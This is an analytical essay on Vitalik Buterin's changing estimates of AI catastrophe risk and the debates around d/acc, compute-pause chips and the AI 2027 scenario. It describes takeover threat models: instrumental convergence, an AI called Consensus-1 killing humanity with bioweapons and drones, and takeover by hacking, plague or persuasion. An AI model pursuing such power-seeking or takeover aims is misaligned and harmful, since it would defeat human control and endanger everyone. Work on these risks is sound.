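# Vitalik Buterin's Estimates of the Risk of AI Takeover, 2023 to 2026

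## The first figure: about 10% in November 2023

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain. He was 19 when he created it, and by late 2023, according to Fortune (2023), his long essays on technology and the future had made him influential well beyond cryptocurrency. He has given several estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence ends in catastrophe: about 10% in November 2023, 8 or 9% in an interview released in July 2024, and 12% in August 2025.

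Specialists call such a number P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably terrible, permanent outcome. These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people then discovered that leading researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far more. People define the term differently, and many give no time horizon. The campaign group PauseAI explains in its *List of p(doom) values* that people most often mean AI taking over from humanity, but that some also count an AI-made biological weapon that kills much of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off.

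AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. It can happen without extinction, if the AI systems keep people alive and even comfortable. Extinction can also happen without takeover, for instance if a group of people uses AI to design a plague that kills everyone. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore be talking about different events.

### The quarrel of autumn 2023

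In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and argued that markets were the way to build it. He treated fear of new inventions as an ideology of stagnation. The following month the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse and he was back within days, but the episode set off a public argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) and whether OpenAI was moving towards it too fast.

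The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, had been growing online for some months. Its adherents hold that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs an AI start-up and posts under the name Beff Jezos. The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed him a few months later. According to the summary of that episode, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), he thinks people who warn of doom are wrong and are also taking humanity in the worst possible direction. The AI safety movement opposed e/acc, and Buterin understood its main message to developers to be that they should just stop.

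Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen on 27 November with *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words. He thanked people from both camps for their comments, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

### From the benefits of technology to the risk of extinction

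Buterin starts from a position close to Andreessen's. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger than any of them. He concludes that delaying progress by even a decade does enormous harm, and writes that he departs from open enthusiasm for progress "with a heavy heart".

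Unlike Andreessen, Buterin thinks technological development needs deliberate direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to pay for that work. Buterin does not believe that the pursuit of profit alone would have led to either result. His programme makes sense only if people can choose which technologies come sooner.

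He then turns to AI, which he doubts belongs in the same class as the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, where many people who dismiss the danger put it. In *My techno-optimism* he describes AI as a new type of mind that may overtake human mental faculties and become the planet's "new apex species". His precedents are humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. Buterin grants that pessimists about inventions like the telephone have on balance always turned out wrong, but if he is right about AI, that record offers little comfort. His argument doesn't show that disaster is likely, though, because a handful of precedents spread over billions of years can hardly supply a probability.

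Buterin expects that many "islands of civilization" would remain to rebuild after climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war, despite the immense harm each could do. But a superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave no survivors because, unlike a virus, it could look for the people it missed. "Even Mars may not be safe", he adds.

To explain why a superintelligent AI might turn against people, Buterin relies on instrumental convergence, an older argument from the AI safety literature. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence would be helped by acquiring resources and making itself safe. The Earth holds many resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the machine's safety, so it could come into conflict with them without any malice. Engineers might try to give the system an explicit goal of protecting people, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to do that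 in a way that still works the first time the system faces an unexpected situation.

Buterin calls all this speculative and warns against hypotheses that depend on complex stories with many steps. But he says the arguments have stood up to more than ten years of scrutiny, so it "seems worth worrying at least a little bit".

### The number

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin relies on other people's estimates of the size of the risk. He reproduces a chart by Rob Bensinger of MIRI that places well-known figures by their P(doom), several of them above 25%. He also cites a 2022 survey in which, he says, machine learning researchers on average saw a 5 to 10% chance that AI "will literally kill us all". He compares this with an ordinary person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes.

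That summary slightly overstates the survey's findings. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, which also covers a takeover with survivors. The median answer was 5% to a general version of the question and 10% to a version about humans failing to control AI. These figures are the probabilities researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expected such an outcome. The word "average" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. When AI Impacts asked a similar question in its next survey, with a horizon of 100 years, the median was again 5% but the mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers.

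Buterin gave his own estimate in a post on X the same day, not in the essay itself. Under the label "AI risk 1: existential risk", he wrote "My p(doom) is around 0.1", or about 10%. That is the top of the range he had quoted from the survey.

It is not clear how Buterin reached this figure. His argument requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with human survival, and that nobody can stop it. He gave no probability for any of these steps, so critics cannot dispute the individual estimates behind the 10%. He also wrote "around" 10%, which could describe an estimate of 8% or 12%.

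The scope of the number is also uncertain. PauseAI notes in its list that Buterin's figure refers specifically to AI takeover. In the essay, however, he discusses existential risk as the death of everyone, and he discusses AI ruling over living humans under a separate heading that begins "Even if we survive". By the essay's usage, the 10% would be the probability of extinction, and the risk of a takeover with survivors would be additional.

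### Survival under a master

Buterin had asked people which fictional future with superintelligence they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels, where people live for centuries in comfort alongside superintelligent Minds. He found the Culture disappointing because the Minds make every important decision and the humans seemed to him like pets.

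He also doesn't think humans could keep giving the orders. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and thinks a long conversation would be enough to get the child to sign a release. He adds that in any competition, civilisations that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, found this plausible but too broad in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), published two days after the essay. His counterexample is chess, a fiercely competitive game that humans still run even though computers play it vastly better. This counts against the claim about competition, but it has less force against the examples of the slave and the child, since a chess program has no goals outside the game.

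Buterin's other great fear is that a small group of people could use AI to control everyone else, and *My techno-optimism* discusses this at length. Even a despot used to depend on delegates and could not watch everyone. Modern transport made distant places easier to rule, and Buterin thinks AI may remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. He observes that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that the same methods would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, hold down an entire country. Its police could let a protest go ahead and quietly find the participants afterwards. With robot armies, there would be no soldiers to refuse orders. If such a regime spread over the world, it might stay in power permanently.

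Nielsen wrote that he had largely missed the point about soldiers and the consent that wars have always required. He also raised a puzzling counterexample. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they behave much better. He found the usual explanations, such as customers' freedom to leave, largely unconvincing.

The two fears lead to conflicting remedies. Many of those who worry about extinction would put advanced AI in the hands of one international consortium. Buterin objects that such a body could turn into a world government, so an attempt to prevent extinction might produce permanent tyranny. On each of three platforms, he had run three polls, each naming a different possible monopolist. They asked whether people would rather see one group get AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine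 polls, seven of them by at least two to one. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research, with compulsory open source for the models still permitted, might be more popular than licensing. Nielsen noted that these polls are weak evidence because people who follow a founder of Ethereum already tend to dislike central authorities. Polling on several platforms does not fix this if the same sort of person follows him on each.

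The opposite remedy is to have many competing AIs so that none dominates, but Buterin doubted that this balance would last. In Ethereum, it had taken a deliberate campaign and constant effort to cut the share of Prysm, the leading program for running the network, from above 70% to under 45%. Among superintelligences that can improve themselves, he thought the strongest might pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance. Nielsen agreed, because information businesses often end with one winner.

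### d/acc

Buterin proposes d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He says the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. With "differential", he acknowledges the influence of effective altruists, who had already argued for "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones.

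The idea behind it is the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to protect against an attack compared with carrying one out. Buterin believes that where defence is easy, free government is easier too. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with weak central power, strong cantons and frequent referendums. He also learned from a failed proposal of his own for Gitcoin, a scheme for funding projects around Ethereum. Gitcoin let donors reward work they valued but gave them no way to mark work they thought harmful, so he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it very hard to punish without either a mob or a central board, and that good defences reduce the need to punish anyone.

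He divides defensive technology into four areas, two in the physical world and two in the world of information.

- **Large-scale physical defence.** Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so Buterin values resilient infrastructure above anti-missile systems. Starlink, the satellite internet service, had kept Ukraine connected through a year and a half of war.
- **Biological defence.** Balvi, a fund that he set up with an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, pays for open-source work against airborne disease. The goal is a world in which, within a month of an outbreak, monitoring has detected it and people everywhere can get a vaccine that local factories can make and that they can take as a nasal spray.
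- **Cyber defence.** A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Applied to a digital passport, it lets people prove that they are unique citizens of a country without disclosing which citizens they are, so a website can keep out fake accounts and still not learn who its users are.
- **Information defence.** On X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. The algorithm selects notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, and passes over those that are merely popular with one side.

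The cyber and information areas differ in whether people agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief who empties a digital wallet is in the wrong, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as misinformation.

These defences are meant to lower the risk by making attacks less damaging, whoever is behind them, and by removing a reason to hand emergency powers to a few people. They address the fear of a permanent tyranny fairly directly, but are a much less direct answer to AI takeover, the risk Buterin put at about 10%. After going through the four areas, he acknowledged that they did not yet address superintelligence, which he called the "big elephant in the room". For that he looked to closer cooperation between people and AI, and eventually to merging the two. Critics later questioned whether defences could hold against a superintelligence at all.

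Buterin claimed that another advantage of d/acc is that it gives developers something to do. People in the safety movement tell developers to stop, while e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes. Buterin would tell them to build profitable things but be much more selective about what they build.

### What Nielsen doubted

Nielsen admired the essay for being "not a totalizing vision". He liked that Buterin made use of markets without glorifying them, and took safety and fairness seriously without making either the only goal. He thought the essay was a more sensible basis for optimism than e/acc or what he called "AI doomerism".

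Nielsen's practical objection is that markets supply too little safety because it is in many respects a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay. He gives the example of Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin appeals to developers' values but does not specify how to change the market so that protective work pays. This is a serious gap in a programme whose selling point is that people can build profitable things.

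Sorting technologies into offensive and defensive is also harder than it seems. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had anticipated some of this and replied that borderline cases do not refute a principle. Nielsen thought the problem went beyond borderline cases because most technologies have both uses. Nielsen was also more pessimistic than Buterin about who would hold power in a d/acc world. In principle anyone may modify open-source software, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and resources to do so, and everyone else has to use what the toolmakers provide.

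A day later he added the objection he considered most important. Societies have usually responded more strongly to a dangerous technology as the threat grew, as they did with the ozone hole, and he sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that response. But there may be "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation, are trivial to make once someone knows how, and cannot be governed once that knowledge is out. If no such recipes exist, d/acc seems to him very sensible. If they do, he calls it a good start that does not address the central long-run problem, because the only protection he can see is never to discover them, and faster work on defence does not prevent their discovery.

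## The 2024 interview: down to 8 or 9%

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, released an interview with Buterin in July 2024 as episode 194 of its podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that Buterin had put the chance of "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at around 10% the year before, and asked if that was still roughly his number. Buterin answered that he had probably moved down slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%".

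He gave that answer about four months before the interview was released. In it he compares the AI of March 2024 with that of March 2023 and mentions that Dencun, an Ethereum upgrade, is a week away. The Ethereum Foundation's *Dencun Mainnet Announcement* (2024) dates the upgrade to 13 March, so the interview was recorded around 6 March.

Only about 100 days had passed since Buterin wrote "around 0.1". He attributed the change to events "over the last year", but most of that year had already passed when he gave the first figure. Some of the drop may be due to the first figure being approximate.

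Wiblin also described the event loosely. He gave extinction only as an example of a terrible outcome, and a few minutes later he treated the same range of figures as the chance of "rogue AI". Buterin accepted both descriptions, so his 8 or 9% may include a takeover that people survive.

### Why he moved down

Buterin's main reason was that AI had progressed more slowly than many people expected. The leap from March 2022 to March 2023 felt bigger to him than the one that followed. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, told a user "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing" and alarmed many people who had not worried before. Sora, which generates video, came a year later, but the gains felt more incremental to him. He still called progress rapid, but he thought timelines in which everything goes to hell within five years had become less likely.

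Wiblin asked why progress might have slowed. Buterin's first theory was that the big jumps all came from one insight, scale. He said developers had gone from treating training as something to spend $100 on to something to spend $1 billion on, and could make that discovery only once, though he admitted that budgets might still reach $1 trillion. Wiblin was surprised that money would already be a bottleneck, since people put the cost of GPT-4 at something like $100 million, far less than a major technology company could afford. But he added that a hundredfold increase, which used to be easy, had become "quite serious business", since from $100 million it would mean $10 billion. Buterin agreed.

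His second theory was that engineers had begun to take the risk seriously and were holding back. On this theory, without the ideas of the AI safety movement, GPT-4.5 would already have been out and would have been significantly scarier. Buterin said he was not convinced, though he saw some signs that companies cared more about going slowly than they had 18 months earlier. Real caution would lower the risk he was estimating, whereas the budget limits in his first theory would mostly delay it.

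He also took some comfort from public awareness, because AI risk was no longer "an obscure nerd interest". But the subject had become polarised. Google had just made the polarisation worse when its Gemini model drew German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse, which turned many people against the whole idea of alignment and safety.

### What happened to the slowdown

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale of general ability. Buterin described the preceding two years correctly by this measure. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6 and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, a gain of about seven points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released days before the recording, scores 126.6, less than a point above GPT-4. The seven-point gain is approximate because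 the early scores have wide, overlapping error ranges. But GPT-4 led for about a year, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) no model since has led for as long.

The slow year ended at about the time he described it. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores up to December 2025, and the fit was best with the bend at 8 April 2024, about a month after the recording. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 afterwards. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, but the interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3.1 times, is entirely above one.

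Epoch AI later analyzed data through September 2026 and dated the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, which is 36 points more than Claude 3 Opus.

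Other measurements also support this. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate is about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 6 for Claude 3 Opus. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, it is nearly five hours, although the range of uncertainty runs from under two hours to about twenty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four measures and found a break in the trend for the index and some of the others.

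These results are also evidence against the theory that there had been only one big insight. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. GPT-4.5, the model Buterin imagined a less cautious industry would already have released, came out in February 2025. It scored 137.6, about five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

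The slowdown was real, but one slow year was weak evidence for a lower estimate. By the same reasoning, the acceleration that followed is a reason to raise it again. His statement about timelines is harder to judge because five years from the recording is March 2029.

### An awkward range of probabilities

Wiblin put his own estimate at around 10%, perhaps slightly higher, and called this "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". He would speed AI up if the risk were one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, because its benefits, including protection against other dangers, would far outweigh the risk. He thought it would be crazy to carry on if the risk were one in two. Between 1% and 10%, he found it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the risk.

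Buterin felt the same pressure and compared it with COVID. He thought the disease was about as bad as possible politically because it was only moderately bad medically. Nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to close everything in January and February 2020 if it had killed 45% of those infected. It fell in between, so people argued over which of the two it resembled. Wiblin thought the response had perhaps gone too far, but would have been right for a disease with three times the fatality rate.

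The comparison fits the politics, but COVID's decision-makers had an easier problem. Doctors could narrow the fatality rate within months by counting deaths, while AI's decision-makers have no comparable count of failed attempts at superintelligence. The middle range may also be easy to act on for anyone who counts future generations, since an 8% chance of extinction is already an expected loss of 640 million of the eight billion people alive today. Buterin's move from 10% to 8 or 9% made no practical difference, because he was still in the range where Wiblin saw no clear answer.

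He added that the best thinking about COVID began when people stopped treating it as a one-dimensional problem, and he took the same view of AI. He preferred to ask which things people should speed up, rather than argue over whether to go faster or slower. This is the premise of d/acc.

### Races between AIs

Buterin said that if one body controlled advanced AI, someone could press a kill switch when it mattered. He said rival countries and companies would also stop racing each other, which they do because they believe the winner takes over the world. He described a milder version, known on the forum LessWrong as a "pivotal act", in which an AI makes the world easier to defend in one action and then switches itself off. It might complete every defence on the d/acc list and burn every chip farm, to gain a couple more decades.

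The alternative is a balance among many AIs, which Buterin had already doubted in his essay. He now called it "polytheistic AI", with one AI for every country and possibly every company and person. He thought this was clearly the better option under any political theory based on history before superintelligence. He said that whether it could last depends on how fast the competitors grow.

Suppose a leader starts with 2.4 units of capability and a follower with 2. The figures in the table are invented, but they follow the three cases he described.

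| Type of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: both double every year | 2.4 to 2 (ratio 1.2) | 4.8 to 4 (1.2) | 9.6 to 8 (1.2) | 19.2 to 16 (1.2) |
| Faster than exponential: each multiplies by its own current level | 2.4 to 2 (1.2) | 5.8 to 4 (1.4) | 33 to 16 (2.1) | 1,101 to 256 (4.3) |
| Sudden leap: both double, and the leader gains a further hundredfold in year 2 | 2.4 to 2 (1.2) | 4.8 to 4 (1.2) | 960 to 8 (120) | 1,920 to 16 (120) |

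With exponential growth, the leader stays 20% ahead, and a balance of power can survive that. If more capable systems also improve faster, a 20% lead grows to more than fourfold in three years. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, which might come from nanotechnology, a hundredfold increase in computing power or a better algorithm. Whoever makes the discovery first can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else does, and so takes over everything. This could be the follower, which would have 800 units against the leader's 9.6 if it made the discovery in year 2. Everyone therefore has a reason to hurry, because being ahead offers little safety.

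The hope that many AIs will keep one another in check therefore depends on growth being no faster than exponential and having no big leaps. Buterin found it hard to believe that AIs in such an unpredictable field would be like "a bunch of horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

So far the competitors have stayed close. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In July 2026, by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point and a half of Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five points behind, or between four and five months at the recent pace. This is some evidence against one competitor pulling far ahead early, but it isn't conclusive, because the index doesn't measure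 power and the two competitors in the second row of the table also look evenly matched for the first year.

Buterin opposed both a single controller and an unregulated race. He suggested that regulators explicitly exempt any model small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware, and said officials in London had liked the idea of separating rules by scale. He also saw merit in the British approach of learning to evaluate models first and intervening later, because governments that act too early will have "cried wolf". But he said restrictions on the largest models only buy time, since even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence, and he wanted people to say what that time was for.

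### Merging with AI

Buterin's own answer was to merge humans with AI, because if superintelligence is going to be in charge anyway, he would rather it were human. He argued that AI will surpass humans because it improves faster, and that even a benign outcome could leave people as pets, which was his complaint about the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

He imagined getting there in steps, starting with better tools for working with AI by keyboard and mouse, then eye tracking and some brain scanning, then brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, and finally uploading human minds. He wanted the interfaces to be open source because the hardware would read people's thoughts. He also saw a political benefit, since a large industry built on such interfaces would have a financial reason to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind. He said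 he could be totally wrong about the path and thought people should explore perhaps ten different ones.

Wiblin called the idea a "false hope". He said dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years, long before the interfaces were ready. Even if they were ready in time, he doubted that the human half would be useful. He said nobody would build a machine around a bird to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, because the bird would only slow it down. He argued that the competition that forces companies and armies to adopt AI would also force them to drop the human, unless somebody could ban AI that worked alone.

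Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while much of success in the world comes from political skill. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that human intelligence evolved largely for politics, through endless deception and counter-deception. Buterin added that developers already build AI around humans, because they train it on huge quantities of human text and video. This shows that human work is good training material, but a system can learn from people and then run without them. Buterin conceded that competition might later remove whatever advantage humans had. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes uploaded minds that copy themselves until none has any leisure left, and Buterin feared that such pressure could select against consciousness. He did not directly answer the point about timing.

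Wiblin also wondered what was so bad about being looked after, since he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing. Buterin pointed to people who make tens of millions and keep working as a sign that many would choose a harder life with more say in it. Wiblin suspected that such people are just more visible than those who are content with a quiet family life, and Buterin agreed that it would be worth finding out whether this is true.

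### Can defence keep up?

The objection that superintelligence may arrive soon applies to all of d/acc. Vaccines and resilient power supplies matter a great deal if superintelligence is 50 years away, but may come too late if it is five years away. Buterin said he put some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500, so he favoured work across the whole range. That is a reason to spread the effort, but doing so offers little protection if superintelligence arrives in five years.

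Another worry was that people would misuse the label. Wiblin expected accelerationists to complain that opponents of any technology could always demand something more defensive instead. Buterin also saw the opposite abuse, with accelerationists calling whatever they are building defensive. He knew the pattern from Ethereum, where people tended to respond to his essays with "10% change of behaviour" and 90% new descriptions of what they were already doing. He accepted that people who share the goal have to enforce good slogans, but said this was true of any ideology. He restated the problem of who would pay for defensive work, which Nielsen had also raised, but didn't solve it.

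Wiblin's most original objection was that defenders can fix flaws in software but can't rewrite human biology in the same way. A program that finds a flaw in software also shows the defender what to fix, and Buterin thought perfect bug-finders would eventually lead to code without bugs. To protect people, he proposed putting machines between them and the dangers they face. He gave the example of Rabby, a cryptocurrency wallet that simulates a transaction and warns the user before any money moves, and he expected AI assistants to do the same for everything people see online.

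As Wiblin noted, this does little against an engineered disease, though air filters in every building might help. Buterin thought both defense and attack could improve suddenly. Better filtering could sharply limit the spread of any airborne disease, but an attacker might move beyond biology to nanotechnology, and Buterin did not know how anyone would defend against that.

Wiblin then raised an argument from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist, that AI will speed up research in every direction at once, and that even one direction could end humanity if it favours attackers strongly enough. Buterin answered that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. His example was that cannons defeated castles, yet it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. The example doesn't fit Dai's case well, because societies survived the fall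 of their castles and could adapt, which is impossible after extinction. Buterin made a stronger point when he said that secure software would remove every scenario in which a superintelligence wins by hacking. He also expected the transition to be rocky even if defence is strong at the end of it, and he was "totally open" to discovering over the next decade that some sectors would have to slow down as well.

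## From new warnings to 12%: January to August 2025

In the 2024 interview, Wiblin objected that protective technology might arrive too late. By the following January, Buterin considered a version of this objection the most compelling argument against d/acc. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) attributes it to critics from the AI safety community, who say human-level AI looks three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, they argue, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous technology, even if this upsets powerful people.

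Buterin's own timeline for superintelligence was much wider, from five to fifty years. He admitted that his 2023 essay had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of it. He now asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away.

He worried that regulations tend to fit the technology of the day and then go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a failed California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million, by Buterin's account, and OpenAI's o1 shifted much of the cost from training a model to running it. He also worried that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

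### Liability

His first fallback is to let people sue over the damage AI causes. He would start by making users liable, because they decide what the AI does. He hopes this would push developers towards tools that follow a person's intentions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and away from systems that act on their own. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but Buterin argues that a developer's average customer is neither, and would demand products that are unlikely to get them sued. He also considers liability reasonable for companies that build models or offer them as a service.

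His more unusual idea is to make people liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory and used its machines to cause a disaster, the laboratory would have to pay too. Owners of dangerous equipment would have a financial reason to secure it, which partly answers Nielsen's complaint that nobody profits from safety.

Liability is still a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so a disaster that kills a million people costs it no more than one that bankrupts it, and after extinction there would be no courts to hear a case. Buterin acknowledges that lawsuits would not restrain militaries either.

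### A pause built into the chips

If Buterin were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Manufacturers would add a trusted chip to all industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided new signatures every week. The signatures would not name a device, so the same set would work for every machine in the world, and the three bodies could not keep one army's data centre running while they shut down everyone else's. As an extra safeguard, the chip could require cryptographic proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain.

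Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, which is one reason he aims to cut computing power by 90 to 99% and not 100%. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. The cut would leave a runaway AI with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power it would otherwise have, and he thinks that could decide whether people manage to stop it.

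Chips already in use have no such lock, so countries would have to agree to the scheme well before the warning signs that would justify using it. The scheme also centralises a lot of power, which Buterin distrusts, by letting any one of three organisations halt the world's industrial AI. But the organisations could only halt AI, and one that abused this power would gain no AI of its own.

Buterin calls both fallbacks "temporary stopgaps", because he expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. He proposes using the time gained to build defences against the three ways he thinks an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another.

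### The quarrel over AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and others. In it, companies build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 either the world is something like a utopia or everyone is dead. In the version that ends in extinction, the United States races China and an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

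Most critics of *AI 2027* disputed its dates. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) also expected superintelligence to arrive later, but he accepted the timetable for the sake of argument and disputed the ending. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

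In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He sees no contradiction. He imagines the leading companies buying, merging with or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all the new technology comes from AIs that already share the wrong goals. Much therefore depends on whether the second-strongest AI is independent and on humanity's side.

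Buterin lists biological defenses already under development. He guesses that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so stopping it could take the full eighteenfold cut, and a tenfold cut would not be enough. The multiplication assumes that the measures work independently, but an attacker would look for a disease that evades several of them at once.

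He adds that machines that sequence unknown viruses in the environment would make it hard for a bioweapon to reach everyone unnoticed. He concedes that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high probability that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

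Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could deploy such defences quickly enough, and that the real event would probably be messier than his story. But he thinks an AI six months behind its competitor would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, though at least one would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making it trustworthy would delay the company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that a takeover and building physical defences would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine.

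Buterin still believes that bug-finding AI will strongly favour defenders over hackers in the long run, provided that everyone has it. He supports this with weak evidence, a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an OpenAI research tool. His better argument is about the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, which think at 2,400 times human speed. If they cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they are much weaker than the scenario requires.

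This shows that secure code should be possible in such a world, but in the story the copies that could write it are on the attacker's side. Buterin accepts that a bug finder available only to the attacker would find many flaws in the short term. Kokotajlo adds that secure computers aren't enough to win a war. Even if France protected its power grid and networks perfectly, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

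**Persuasion.** Defences are useless if an AI convinces people that they don't need any. Buterin wants a more fragmented internet, where no single voice reaches everyone, and a personal AI that runs on each user's own device and acts in that user's interests. He points to an existing Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone to check links and rumours. Each user would then have a slightly weaker superintelligence to help them resist a superintelligent persuader. He says that in a short crisis it might be enough to give this help to politicians, civil servants and key people in companies.

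Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy assistant to hand out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, raised a more practical doubt in the comments, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI in advance that could talk people out of them. His example of a mild and foreseeable harm counts against the assumption that people will build a defence simply because they can.

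### The 12% answer

On 12 August 2025, Liron Shapira released an episode of his podcast, Doom Debates, in which he and Buterin discussed whether d/acc would protect humanity from superintelligent AI. Shapira puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. A little over nine minutes into the recording, Buterin gave his own figure as 12%.

The 12% figure has mostly circulated without its context. A widely used online table of P(doom) values replaced Buterin's 10% with 12%. Its entry for him gives a date but no time limit or reason, and it doesn't specify whether the 12% covers extinction, a takeover that people survive, or both. Anyone who compares the two versions of the table sees a small rise and misses the fall to 8 or 9% in between.

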